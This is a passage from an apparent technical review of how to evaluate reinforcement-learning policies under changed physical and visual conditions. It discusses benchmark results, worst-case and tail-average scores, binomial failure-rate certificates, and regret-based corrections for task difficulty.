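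The percentages from RL-ViGen are also approximate. Wibowo and colleagues had no table of training scores, so they read them off the published learning curves with a digitising tool and averaged the last tenth of training. They ran no significance tests. This matters for close comparisons, such as the losses of 23 per cent for PIE-G and 25 per cent for SRM under mild changes to a video background. The approximation doesn't affect PIE-G's fall from 71 to 16 per cent success when the camera moved further, because both figures come directly from the benchmark.

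The larger gap is that most of the changes in these benchmarks are visual, and none of the results compares one physical parameter with another. The results are good evidence that a test with new colours doesn't cover a new camera angle, but they don't show whether a test with new masses covers new friction values. That could well be more likely, because both parameters act through the dynamics and a policy may compensate for them in the same way.

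### Changes during an episode

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a newer benchmark, compares many more policies and also varies when the change happens. It builds on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tabletop tasks in which a robot arm follows a written instruction, such as putting a can of soup in a basket. It adds 22 fixed shifts, which are in place before the episode starts, and 20 shifts that occur while the robot is working. Most of the 17 policies it tests are large models that learned mainly from recorded demonstrations rather than by trial and reward. The tests use released versions of the policies on eight held-out tasks, so they are similar enough to the frozen tests of reinforcement learning to be useful here.

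The policies succeeded between 63.8 and 98.5 per cent of the time on the ordinary version of the tasks. Their average success rates ranged from 33.9 to 71.2 per cent under the fixed shifts and from 35.3 to 81.8 per cent under changes during an episode. The paper concludes that ordinary success does not reliably predict robustness. It gives the example of FastWAM, which succeeds more often than π0.5 on the ordinary tasks (97.8 against 93.3 per cent) but less often when something changes during the episode (70.1 against 73.8 per cent).

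Such reversals are uncommon. The rank correlation between the average under fixed shifts and the average under changes during an episode is 0.91, and the same four policies make up the top four on both averages.

The agreement disappears when the averages are broken down by category. Among the fixed shifts, the benchmark separates changes to the environment, such as objects blocking the view, from changes to the observations, such as a moved camera. The correlation between the policies' rankings in these two categories is 0.03. FastWAM ranks fourth of the 17 policies for environment changes, with 84.7 per cent success, and last for observation changes, with 5.2 per cent. On the only fixed shift that affects execution, 15 of the 17 policies succeeded at most 5 per cent of the time, including MolmoAct2, which has the highest average over all the fixed shifts. MolmoAct2 succeeded 90.4 per cent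 of the time when disruptions to execution occurred during the episode.

Those last two figures come from different disruptions, so timing may not explain the gap. For a few changes, *LIBERO-Pro2.0* has matched pairs, in which a similar change is either present from the start or introduced later. LingBot-VA, one of the stronger policies, succeeded 56.7 per cent of the time if the target container was in a new place from the start and 29.2 per cent if it moved during the episode. With camera changes, it succeeded 6.3 per cent of the time if the change was present from the start and 60.8 per cent if it came later. Neither kind of test is therefore consistently harder than the other. A late camera change leaves the robot some time with a familiar view, which may be enough to finish part of the task.

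The benchmark also combined shifts. π0.5 succeeded 70.0 per cent of the time under one fixed shift and 92.5 per cent under another. If the two caused failures independently, its success rate under both together should be 0.700 × 0.925 = 65 per cent, but it was 12.5 per cent. By the same calculation, Cosmos Policy should have succeeded 87 per cent of the time, but it succeeded 12.9 per cent. These results appear to strongly support the view that a result covers only the shift that was tested, since good results under each shift alone did not carry over to the combination. However, the combination may have made most of the tasks impossible, in which case the collapse has little to do with the policies. All five policies in this comparison scored between 9 and 13 per cent, and a policy that always completed one of the eight tasks and never the others would score 12.5 per cent.

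### A narrow test can still predict

A narrow test can still be useful if its result correlates with something people care about. For example, a simulated test with one disturbance might identify the policies that work on a real robot, even if the real robot never encounters that exact disturbance.

In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm in simulation to insert a peg in a hole, screw in a table leg and fit a drawer. Training runs that differed only in the random seed sometimes produced very different behaviour. On the peg task, some policies learned to turn the peg by dropping it above the hole and grasping it again, which works in simulation but depends on precise timing and usually fails on the real robot. To avoid such policies, they trained several, added noise to each one's actions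 in simulation, and kept the one that succeeded most often. They report that the success rate under this noise "correlates well with real-world performance".

The relation has a plausible explanation. A real arm never moves exactly as commanded, because its joints have friction and its motors respond with a delay. Even after the simulator was fitted to the real robot, joint positions in simulation and reality differed by a little under 2 degrees on average, compared with about 7 degrees before. Noise in the actions produces roughly similar errors. A policy that depends on perfect timing to catch a falling peg will fail under either kind of error.

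The evidence for the correlation is thin, though. In describing the selection step, they don't say how many policies they compared, how much noise they added or how strong the correlation was. A correlation across two or three policies could easily be chance. It also matters whether they put the low-scoring policies on the robot as often as the high-scoring ones, since otherwise there would be little to compare.

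The study also shows why the researchers wanted a better measure than ordinary success in simulation. The policies run on the real robot used camera images and learned by imitating the selected policies. In simulation, they succeeded 84 per cent of the time on the drawer, 55 per cent on the peg and 44 per cent on the table leg. On the robot, they succeeded in 8 of 52 attempts on the drawer (15 per cent), but 85 per cent of the time on the peg and 56 per cent on the leg. The scoring may explain part of the difference, because the real robot could keep trying and failed only if a person had to step in. Still, anyone who used the simulated scores to decide which task was ready for the robot would have picked the drawer first.

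Increasing the number of demonstrations for the camera-based policies from 10,000 to 80,000 also made little difference in simulation but significantly improved performance on the robot. So the ordinary simulated score did not show differences between policies that mattered in practice, though a test with a well-chosen disturbance might have.

None of this contradicts Wibowo and colleagues. In their terms, action noise and the errors of a real arm are both changes in dynamics, so one can be expected to predict the other. The noise test did not make the final policies robust in general. When Yin and colleagues raised the time the policy takes to compute an action to 60 milliseconds, the robot's movements became jittery and performance dropped substantially. A developer using a narrow test as a stand-in therefore has to know which errors to expect in use, and so needs the assumption that Kirk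 and colleagues say is missing.

### Competent at something else

A policy may score low because it can't act sensibly in the new environment, or because it skilfully pursues the wrong goal. The second case, called goal misgeneralisation, arises when two goals earn the same reward in training but different rewards in the test.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with agents that walk through small mazes to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. They trained 108 agents, 12 on a single object and 96 on one object followed by another. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects. The objects included one colour and two shapes that the agents had never seen. They ran 100 episodes for every pair and recorded whether the agent reached the first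 object, the second object or neither within 200 steps.

The agents had fairly consistent preferences, even between objects that played no part in their training. If they had simply been lost, their choices should have shown no pattern. Each object was given a score for each agent, using the Elo system that ranks chess players, and the scores were fitted to three quarters of the pairs. In the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties, the scores predicted which object the agent would choose more often with 89.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

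Some of the preferences were unexpected. An agent trained on red crosses went mostly for crosses of any colour, while an agent trained on red diamonds went mostly for red things, and its choices depended much less on shape. Agents trained on two objects in turn often kept a preference for features of the first one. Although the cross-trained and diamond-trained agents had both learned the ordinary task, the cross-trained agent would look robust in a test that changed only the goal's colour, and the diamond-trained agent would look robust in a test that changed only its shape.

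A single return would hide most of this. In training, each step gives a reward of −0.1, and reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Suppose a tester wants the agent to fetch red objects, puts a red ring and a blue cross in the maze, and keeps the episode going until the agent reaches the ring or 200 steps have passed. An agent that walks straight to the blue cross and stays there has a return of −20, and so does an agent that walks into a wall 200 times. A developer would want to tell them apart, because the first needs a different goal and the second needs to learn how to move. Recording which object the agent reached is enough to do that.

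Brown and Young trained each agent from only one seed, using one network design and one kind of maze. The agents typically didn't pursue most of the objects, and the 89.7 per cent describes the direction of their preferences, not how reliably they reached anything. Plain failure and misdirected skill both occurred, often in the same agent. Misdirected skill is probably less common in tests of physical parameters, because making a walking robot's torso heavier doesn't usually give it another goal to pursue.

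Something similar happens with large robot policies. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* describes policies that carry out the usual grasping movement after the testers have removed the object, and that reach for the place where the object usually stood in training. The success rate in such cases may be zero even though the arm moves well. A high success rate can also overstate robustness. Most of the 17 policies scored above 85 per cent with reworded instructions, but some policies moved in almost the same way when the testers replaced the instruction with meaningless symbols. Rewording does not affect a policy that ignores its instruction, so at least part of the apparent robustness to language may come from policies not using it.

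### What evidence would settle the dispute

The first two views disagree about how well a policy's score on one shift predicts its scores on others, which an experiment could resolve. Researchers would take policies that perform about equally well in the training range and score each one on a sweep over a single parameter, such as mass. Other people, without access to those scores, would choose different shifts, such as a delayed motor, a moved camera or a floor that becomes slippery halfway through, and the researchers would score the policies on those too. A rank correlation near 1 between the two sets of scores would support the first view, and one near 0 would support the second.

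The group has to be fairly large, because ρ varies by chance even when there is no real relation. Its standard deviation is then 1/√(n − 1) for n policies, which is 0.45 for six policies and 0.25 for 17. A correlation of 0.5 among six policies would be very little evidence of a relation, while among 17 it would be two standard deviations from zero.

The results of *LIBERO-Pro2.0* provide a rough test of the idea. The table shows the rank correlation between several scores and the policies' average success under changes during an episode.

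| Score used to rank the 17 policies | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks, no shift | 0.93 |
| All 22 fixed shifts | 0.91 |
| Fixed changes to the environment | 0.94 |
| Fixed changes to the robot's state | 0.79 |
| Fixed changes to the observations | 0.08 |

The narrow test with fixed changes to the environment predicts the broad average about as well as any test could, but the one with fixed changes to the observations doesn't predict it at all. Neither view fits both results, and a developer couldn't have told in advance from the two categories which result would carry over.

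The first row is the most important because it shows that success on the ordinary tasks, which have no shift, predicts the order of the policies as well as the 22 fixed shifts do. Some of the policies are better than others at everything, and almost any test will detect that. The same pattern holds among the 12 policies that succeed more than 90 per cent of the time on the ordinary tasks, where the correlations are 0.83 for ordinary success and 0.79 for the fixed shifts. A high correlation therefore doesn't justify an out-of-range test unless the test predicts performance under other shifts better than the in-range score does. To check this, the experiment should start with policies that are equally good in range.

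The benchmark is only a substitute for that experiment. The same team chose both sets of shifts and deliberately matched some of them, which should raise the correlation. Several of the 17 policies are variants of one model, so the set amounts to fewer than 17 independent cases. None of the scores comes from a sweep over one physical parameter, so the table can't show whether a policy that handles a heavier load will also handle a slippery floor.

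## The case for worst-case scores and statistical certificates

If the developer has to specify at the start which loads and floors the policy must handle, it matters less whether a score with heavier loads predicts performance on slippery floors. Robust control, the branch of engineering that designs controllers for machines whose exact properties the designer doesn't know, works this way. The designer specifies a set of parameter values in advance and judges a controller by its worst performance anywhere in that set.

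A policy can have a high average score and still fail consistently in part of the test range. Suppose a company sells robots of different masses and tests two policies at 100 masses spread evenly over the expected range. The first policy always succeeds at 97 masses and never at the other three. The second succeeds 95 per cent of the time at every mass. The first has the higher mean, but each robot's mass is fixed, so about three customers in a hundred would own a robot that always fails.

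Write Θ for the declared set and J(π, θ) for the expected return of policy π at parameter value θ. The maximin objective is then

max over π of [ min over θ in Θ of J(π, θ) ].

Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *RRLS*, define robust reinforcement learning as the search for policies with the best worst-case performance. Testing a frozen policy involves only the inner minimum, which is that policy's worst-case performance. In the example of the object on a line, the score is a cost, so the worst case is the highest cost. For Θ from 0.5 to 1.5, the policy u = −x has a worst-case cost of 1.33, at both ends of the set. Any other gain has a higher cost at one end, so a gain of 1 is the maximin choice among policies of the form u = −kx.

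Calculating a policy's mean return outside the training range requires the weights in p_test, but calculating its worst-case return requires only the set of values to test. That set usually also includes the training range, so a policy that fails at a familiar value gets a low worst-case score even if it does well at unfamiliar ones.

### Averaging over the worst cases

Judging a policy by a single value of θ can be too severe, particularly if that value is very unlikely. Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, use what they call a "softer version" of the maximin objective. It requires a probability distribution over θ and a fraction ε. Let y be the return that the policy falls below with probability ε when θ is drawn from the distribution. The objective is the mean return over those bad values:

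E[ J(π, θ) | J(π, θ) ≤ y ], where P( J(π, θ) ≤ y ) = ε.

The conditional value at risk, or tail average, is the mean return over the worst ε fraction of parameter settings θ. With ε = 1 it is the ordinary mean, and as ε approaches 0 it approaches the worst case. In each training iteration, EPOpt draws 240 parameter settings and runs one episode in each. With ε = 0.1, it then updates the policy using only the 24 episodes with the lowest returns. Some of those episodes may have gone badly by chance rather than because of θ.

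Rajeswaran and colleagues varied mass, friction, joint damping and inertia in simulated robots, and tested the policies on a grid of settings.

| ε in training | Mean return | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3,224 | 1,198 | 1,354 | 3,461 |
| 0.5 | 3,122 | 984 | 1,196 | 3,430 |
| 0.1 | 3,063 | 1,618 | 2,848 | 3,286 |
| 0.05 | 2,889 | 1,662 | 2,633 | 2,939 |

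Lowering ε from 1 to 0.1 reduces the mean by 5 per cent and more than doubles the 10th percentile. A developer who looked only at the mean would choose the policy trained with ε = 1, even though its bad cases are much worse. However, the 5th percentile rises by only 35 per cent, so the policy trained with ε = 0.1 still has a region where it does poorly. Rajeswaran and colleagues use the 10th percentile as a proxy for the worst case, which here overstates that policy's safety.

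### Finding the worst value

For most policies, nobody can calculate the minimum over Θ, so the tester has to estimate it. The tester can run the policy on a grid, which is thorough with one or two parameters, but the number of grid points grows quickly with more. Random sampling avoids this growth but can miss small regions where the policy fails. If the policy fails in 1 per cent of the set, 240 random draws will miss every failure about 9 per cent of the time.

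The tester can also search for failure directly. *UACER* (2025) and *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) both sweep over parameters such as mass and friction, then freeze the policy and train a new adversary against it, which is a second policy rewarded for making the first do badly. This search can find failures that a coarse grid would miss, but a poorly trained adversary will make the tested policy look robust.

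All three methods examine only part of the set, so they tend to underestimate how bad the worst case is. Random variation between episodes has the opposite effect, because the lowest of many noisy averages is usually low partly by chance. On a grid of 1,000 settings, a policy that was equally good everywhere would have a measured minimum about 3.2 standard errors below its true return. A careful tester therefore reruns the worst setting with new episodes.

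The result also depends on whether θ can change during an episode. In the object example, if θ stays at one value between 0.5 and 1.5, policy A, which infers θ from its first push, has a worst cost of 1.25, and the simple policy u = −x has a worst cost of 1.33. If an adversary can change θ at every step, policy A's cost can be infinite, as in the previous section, while the simple policy's worst cost is still 1.33. Zouitine and colleagues note that the constant and changing versions lead to the same optimal values only under idealised assumptions that most real cases don't meet.

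### The Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite and its successors

Zouitine and colleagues released the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite (RRLS), which turned worst-case testing into a standard benchmark. Each of its six simulated tasks has sets of conditions that vary one or two physical parameters, and five of the tasks also have sets that vary three. In the Walker task, for example, floor friction ranges from 0.1 to 4.0, with a reference value of 0.7. The suite tests a policy on a uniform grid over each set and reports the worst and average returns.

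Zouitine and colleagues compared five training methods on five of the tasks, with three parameters varied and ten training runs per method. TD3 is a standard algorithm that trains only at the reference values. Domain randomisation draws new values from the set for every episode. The other three methods train against an adversary, which picks parameter values in M2TD3, applies forces to the robot in RARL, and interferes with the robot's actions in NR-MDP. Scores are scaled so that TD3 gets 0 and M2TD3 gets 1 in each column, so they are comparable only within a column.

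| Method | Worst case | Average |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 0 | 0 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| M2TD3 | 1 | 1 |
| RARL | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| NR-MDP | −0.58 | −0.58 |

M2TD3 has the best worst-case score and domain randomisation has the best average score, which is what each method optimises. RARL beats ordinary TD3 on the worst case but is worse on average, so a buyer who rarely meets extreme conditions might reasonably prefer TD3. M2TD3's worst-case lead is uncertain, because the gap between the two leading methods is 0.48 and the reported spread for each is about 1. The lead is much clearer for the four-legged Ant, at 1.0 ± 0.27 against 0.06 ± 0.16.

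Worst-case testing over a grid measures extrapolation only for some methods. Domain randomisation trains on the same set that the grid covers, so its test is in-range. TD3 trains at a single point, so nearly every test setting is outside its training range. Supporters of worst-case testing can accept this difference because they care about performance over the declared set, not which values appeared in training.

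Later benchmarks have widened the range of disturbances. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), the source of the noise results in the previous section, has more than sixty tasks and can disturb observations, actions and the environment. The disturbances are either random or chosen by an adversary, which can be a large language model that receives the current state and reward and returns a false state. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collected 17 training algorithms and tested them in 273 configurations. The robust methods did better than standard ones on average, but both groups got markedly worse as the shifts grew. The kind of shift a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it did well, so a policy trained against the worst-case mass still needs to be tested across a range of masses.

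### From a score to a statistical bound

Even at a single setting, a good score may be luck. A policy that fails 20 per cent of the time has an 11 per cent chance of completing ten episodes in a row. A statistical certificate accounts for this by giving an upper bound on the true failure rate, together with the probability that the bound is wrong.

Suppose a tester runs N independent episodes and sees k failures. The exact binomial bound, known as the Clopper–Pearson bound, is the failure rate p at which k or fewer failures would occur with probability α:

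Σ C(N, j) p^j (1 − p)^(N − j) = α, summed over j = 0 to k.

If there are no failures, only the first term remains. Then (1 − p)^N = α, and the bound is

p = 1 − α^(1/N).

A tester who certifies nine settings has nine chances to be wrong. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error equally among them, so a joint error of 5 per cent gives each setting α = 0.05/9 = 0.0056. To certify a failure rate below 5 per cent, the tester needs more than ln(0.0056)/ln(0.95), or about 101.2, episodes without a failure at each setting. That means 102 episodes per setting, or 918 in total. A single setting tested alone would need 59, so covering nine settings less than doubles the number of episodes at each.

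GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) apply this method in *CORE-RL* to policies that a buyer can run but not inspect. In one test, a simulated car has to complete a navigation task while limiting its safety cost, a running total of unsafe behaviour. An episode counts as a failure if the car doesn't complete the task or the safety cost exceeds 100. They multiplied the standard mass and friction each by 0.75, 1.00 or 1.25, giving nine settings, and ran 10,000 episodes at each. A policy passes at a setting if the upper bound on its failure rate is at most 5 per cent. The joint confidence level is 90 per cent, so the nine bounds share a 10 per cent chance of error. At that level, 88 episodes without a failure would be enough to pass at each setting.

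They tested four policies, trained with the standard algorithms PPO and TRPO and with "Lagrangian" versions of both, which penalise safety cost during training.

| Policy | Observed failure rate | Upper bound | Settings passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 18.2–21.6% | 19.1–22.6% | 0 of 9 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.8–18.1% | 11.6–19.0% | 0 of 9 |
| TRPO | 17.4–21.9% | 18.3–22.9% | 0 of 9 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 4.6–5.3% | 5.1–5.8% | 0 of 9 |

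The four verdicts are identical, but the results behind them differ widely. TRPO-Lagrangian had an observed failure rate below 5 per cent at eight of the nine settings and missed certification narrowly. It also missed certification at the standard mass and friction, where the observed rate was 4.8 per cent and the bound was 5.3 per cent. Its verdict is therefore not evidence that the shift hurt its performance, and changing mass and friction hardly affected its failure rate.

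PPO-Lagrangian failed about 18 per cent of the time at the lowest friction and 11 per cent at the highest. PPO and TRPO failed more often at the highest friction. The worst setting therefore differs between policies, and a tester who used one "hard" setting for all of them would have underestimated the worst-case failure rate of some.

Verdicts close to the threshold depend partly on chance. In one set of experiments by GS and colleagues, the TRPO-Lagrangian car failed with a bound of 5.1 per cent, but passed with a bound of 4.9 per cent when they added a little normally distributed noise to its actions. The noise probably didn't make the car safer, since the difference is well within sampling error. A policy with an observed failure rate of 4.7 per cent would need about 27,500 episodes per setting to pass.

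GS and colleagues suggest saving effort by adding episodes only while certification still looks feasible. But the exact bound assumes that the tester fixes the number of episodes, N, in advance. A tester who checks after every batch and stops at the first pass will certify bad policies more often than the stated error rate allows.

Bounds on the return can be much weaker than bounds on failures. GS and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which needs only the highest and lowest possible values. For the TRPO-Lagrangian car without noise, the mean return over 10,000 episodes was 23.35, and the guaranteed lower limit was −276.64. That limit is correct but too low to be of much use to a buyer, because the calculation allows for returns spread over about 20,000 points.

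### A learned measure of progress

Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal (2026), in *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, use the word "certificate" for something quite different. They consider series of related tasks, such as driving a car to a goal that moves a fixed distance from one task to the next. The dynamics are the same throughout. Their certificate is a function C(s, i) that assigns a number to state s in task i and is meant to measure progress. It has to meet four conditions:

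- C is at least zero in safe states along the demonstrations.
- C falls by at least a fixed amount at every step until the goal.
- C is higher at the goal of one task than at the start of the next.
- C is negative in unsafe states.

These conditions prove that a demonstration reaches its goal safely. C starts at a finite value, decreases steadily, and can't fall below zero in safe states, so the demonstration must reach the goal in a limited number of steps. It also can't pass through an unsafe state on the way, because C would become negative there, which the conditions rule out.

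Subramanian and colleagues train a neural network to approximate C. A planner generates successful attempts at the first four or five tasks and attempts that end in an unsafe state. Training penalises the network wherever it violates a condition. They then run each agent on 6 or 15 later tasks and count the states in which its behaviour violates the conditions. In their experiments, agents with lower violation rates solved more of the unseen tasks.

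The proof covers only the demonstrations, and only if C meets the conditions exactly. It does not bound how often an agent will fail in a new task. The network was also trained on the first few tasks and then applied to later ones, so the measure itself has to extrapolate. It agrees with success partly by construction, because every step after a collision counts as a violation. The tester still has to run the agent on the new tasks, where success is easy to count directly. The method's main advantage over a failure rate is that it can identify the states where progress stopped.

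### Objections and replies

A declared set may leave out conditions that the policy will meet. In RRLS, the two-parameter set for the Hopper robot varies the torso's mass from 0.1 to 3.0, which excludes the listed reference mass of 3.53. A policy could therefore have an excellent worst-case score over the set and still fall over with the standard torso. The set may also omit a whole kind of change, such as sensor noise. Normally distributed sensor noise, at the lower of the two levels GS and colleagues tried, raised the TRPO-Lagrangian car's failure rate from 4.6 to 74 per cent, while changes of 25 per cent in mass and friction had little effect.

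Defenders can reply that readers can at least see what a declared set omits. Robustness also sometimes extends to parameters that were held fixed in training. Rajeswaran and colleagues trained a policy with varying friction, damping and inertia but a constant torso mass. The policy still worked across a broad range of masses, though not as broad as when training varied the mass too. They also propose updating the distribution over θ with data from the real machine, which would reduce the risk of omitting something but requires retraining the policy.

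If the set is very wide, every policy may look bad. In the object example, the lowest worst-case cost that any fixed gain can achieve for θ between a and b is (a + b)²/(4ab). This is 1.33 for 0.5 to 1.5, 8.0 for 0.1 to 3, and 76 for 0.01 to 3. At θ = 0 the actuator does nothing, so including it would give every policy an infinite cost. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) found the same pattern with sets of possible rewards instead of physical parameters, where the worst-case return of a fixed policy rose as the set shrank. A tester can base the limits on measurements of real machines, or report the worst case for several sets of increasing width. A tail average also helps if the extreme values are rare.

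Certificates at grid points leave gaps. GS and colleagues tested friction at 1.00 and 1.25 times the standard value, and their bounds don't cover 1.10 unless the failure rate changes smoothly between the two. A grid of 1,000 settings would have smaller gaps, but with a joint error of 5 per cent, each point would need 194 episodes without a failure, or 194,000 in total. Drawing a new θ at random for every episode covers the whole range with far fewer episodes. However, the bound then applies to the average failure rate over the range, which can hide a dangerous region just as a mean return can.

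A mathematical proof can cover the values that testing misses when the equations are simple enough. Under the policy u = −x, each push multiplies the object's distance from zero by |1 − θ|, which is at most 0.5 for any θ from 0.5 to 1.5. The distance therefore at least halves at every step, even if θ keeps changing. Comparable proofs for neural networks usually require access to the network, and the buyers GS and colleagues have in mind don't get that access.

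Finally, a certificate covers one trained policy, not the method that produced it. GS and colleagues trained each algorithm from a single seed, so another run of TRPO-Lagrangian could pass at all nine settings or fail badly. This limit doesn't matter to a buyer, who will use exactly the network that was tested and can test again after any retraining. But a researcher who wants to recommend a training method has to certify policies from many runs.

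## Whether a changed score reflects the policy or the difficulty of the task

Suppose a walking robot falls in 5 per cent of episodes at its normal weight and in 30 per cent when it carries a heavy load. The policy may be bad at carrying loads, or it may be that no policy could do much better with that load. Changing θ changes both how well the policy suits the environment and how hard the task is, and the return combines the two:

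J(π, θ) = J*(θ) − regret(π, θ).

J*(θ) is the highest expected return that any policy could achieve at θ, and the regret is how far the tested policy's expected return falls below it. If both returns drop by 20, the policy's score is worse but its regret is unchanged.

In the example of the object on a line, J* is 1 for every positive θ, because a policy with gain 1/θ brings the object to zero with its first push. Any cost above 1 is therefore regret. In most tasks the best possible score does change, usually by an unknown amount.

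### Better scores outside the range

In MountainCar, a task in the benchmark by Packer and colleagues, policies did better outside the training range than inside it. The policy pushes a car left or right to get it to the top of a hill. It loses one point per step, and an episode succeeds if the car reaches the top within 110 steps. The strength of the push and the mass of the car vary. The table gives success rates in per cent for feed-forward networks, with one result from Pendulum for comparison.

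| Task and algorithm | Default | In range | Out of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar, A2C | 79.78 | 84.10 | 89.72 |
| MountainCar, PPO | 99.96 | 84.12 | 90.21 |
| MountainCar, EPOpt-PPO | 74.42 | 84.86 | 87.42 |
| Pendulum, A2C | 100.00 | 99.86 | 90.27 |

A2C's higher score on unfamiliar cars than on familiar ones probably reflects an easier task rather than a better ability to cope with unfamiliar cars. Packer and colleagues suggest that the Extreme version consists mostly of easy settings, such as a light car with a strong push, which gets to the top in a few steps. To check this, they plotted the reward of A2C policies trained at the default values for each combination of push and mass. The reward was higher in the regions that belong to the Extreme version, and the largest of those regions had a strong push. The heatmaps for PPO and for A2C with a recurrent network looked similar.

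A high reward shows that a setting allows a fast climb, because the best possible policy does at least as well. A low reward may mean either that the setting is hard or that the tested policy is bad at it. The heatmaps therefore support the explanation but don't prove it.

The in-range scores are further evidence. The three algorithms score within a point of each other in range, although their scores at the default values run from 74 to almost 100 per cent. This would make sense if no policy could climb the hill in 110 steps in about 16 per cent of the in-range settings. The default push is 0.001 and the default mass 0.0025, while the training range runs from 0.0005 to 0.005 for the push and from 0.001 to 0.005 for the mass. If difficulty depends on push divided by mass, 15.6 per cent of these settings are harder than the default, which fits the explanation. The close match may be partly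 luck, but if the explanation is right, PPO's fall from 99.96 to 84.12 per cent is not evidence of a weakness in its policies.

On Pendulum, A2C succeeded less often outside the training range, and the heatmap showed lower rewards in the Extreme version than in the Random one. Part of this drop may again come from the task rather than the expected failure to extrapolate, because a longer and heavier pendulum takes more force to lift. Packer and colleagues also trained policies on the Extreme version and tested them there. Those results would give a rough idea of what is achievable, but the three summary scores don't include them.

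The size of a drop also depends on how the ranges were chosen. Packer and colleagues set them by hand so that a policy trained at the default values would struggle in the Random version and fail in the Extreme one. PPO's success rate on Hopper fell from 85.54 per cent at the default to 10.36 per cent out of range, while on CartPole it fell only from 100 to 86.20 per cent. Narrower ranges for Hopper would probably have produced a smaller drop from the same policies, so the difference does not show that hopping policies are more fragile than balancing policies. On MountainCar, the ranges did not have the intended effect.

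### A score that improves as the policy gets worse

A small change to the object example makes the return and the regret move in the same direction. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the object starts at x = 3 and the motor can't push harder than 1 in either direction. Training again covers θ from 0.5 to 1.5 and produces the policy u = −x, cut off at the motor's limit. The object can't move further than θ in one step, so after t steps it is at least 3 − θt from zero. With a specialist policy given θ, the object is exactly this far from zero after each step until it gets there, so the specialist's cost is the lowest possible.

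| θ | Policy's cost | Specialist's cost | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22.83 | 22.75 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 14.00 | 14.00 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 11.25 | 11.25 | 0 |
| 1.8 | 11.44 | 10.44 | 1.00 |
| 1.9 | 13.58 | 10.21 | 3.37 |
| 2 | infinite | 10.00 | infinite |

At θ = 1.9 the object moves from 3 to 1.1 and then overshoots to −0.8. It then swings back and forth across zero, and its distance from zero shrinks by only a tenth each time. The policy is now close to failing, yet its return is higher than at θ = 1 (−13.58 compared with −14), because the stronger motor brings the object so much closer to zero in the first two steps. Meanwhile, the regret has risen from 0 to 3.37. A tester who compared only the two returns would conclude that the policy extrapolates well, even though it would fail with a motor about 5 per cent stronger.

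### Ways to correct for difficulty

The most direct correction is to train a specialist at each test value and calculate the regret. *Model-Based Transfer Learning for Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) has convenient notation for this. Adapted to θ, J(π_θ, θ′) is the return of a policy trained at θ and tested at θ′. The estimated regret of a policy π at θ′ is then

regret(π, θ′) ≈ J(π_θ′, θ′) − J(π, θ′).

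Measuring the first term requires a training run, while the second requires only a test. *Dreaming of Many Worlds* (Prasanna, Farid and colleagues, 2024) trained agents on Walker for 500,000 steps with ten seeds. At that rate, training specialists at 20 values of gravity would take 200 training runs, or 100 million steps in total. A grid of 20 values of gravity by 20 of actuator strength would take 2 billion steps.

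Regret has the units of the reward, so a regret of 5 may be trivial in one task and a disaster in another. Dividing by the specialist's return gives a share:

share(π, θ) = J(π, θ) / J(π_θ, θ).

This works if returns are positive and zero means that the policy achieved nothing. It breaks down in MountainCar, where returns are negative. If the specialist takes 80 steps and the tested policy 100, the share is −100/−80 = 1.25, as if the slower policy were better. Subtracting the return of a policy that acts at random avoids this:

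score(π, θ) = (J(π, θ) − J(random, θ)) / (J(π_θ, θ) − J(random, θ)).

The score is 0 for random behaviour and 1 for the specialist, and adding a constant to every return doesn't change it. The random policy needs no training, so it adds little compute. However, the score becomes unstable where the specialist barely outperforms random behaviour, because the denominator is then close to zero.

A cheaper measure is the drop in mean return from the training set of parameter values to the test set, which needs no specialists. Kirk and colleagues call it the generalisation gap. They warn that it is zero for a policy performing at chance in both sets, and that a test set from a different distribution may simply be easier or harder. If the reward functions also differ between the sets, the size of the gap may mean little. Splitting each return into J* and regret, averaged over each set, shows where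 these problems come from:

gap(π) = [J*(train) − J*(test)] + [regret(π, test) − regret(π, train)].

The first bracket is the change in difficulty and the second is the change in the policy. In MountainCar, A2C has a gap of −5.62 points if the out-of-range score serves as the test return. That gap alone is not enough to determine whether the second bracket is positive.

But the first bracket is the same for every policy, so it cancels when a tester subtracts one policy's gap from another's on the same two sets. Testers can therefore use the gap to rank policies by how much their regret grew, even if they can't use it to measure how much any one policy lost. The ranking can still favor the policy at chance, whose regret may be huge in both sets. Kirk and colleagues recommend looking first at test performance in specific settings, then using the gap to break ties or when a developer cares more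 about a predictable score than a high one.

The fixed success thresholds that Packer and colleagues used require no extra training, but they don't adjust to difficulty. Reaching the top in 110 steps is hard for a heavy car with a weak push and trivial for a light car with a strong push. A tester could instead count a climb as a success if it took at most 10 per cent longer than the specialist's, but would then have to train the specialists.

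### Oracles for genetic circuits

Specialists are practical when the tester needs only a few of them and simulations are fast. Kobiela, Oyarzún and Gutmann (2026), in *Sequential Design of Genetic Circuits Under Uncertainty With Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies in simulation to choose a series of five laboratory experiments. Here θ is a set of biochemical rates that differ between laboratories. The policies don't receive θ but can infer something about it from earlier results.

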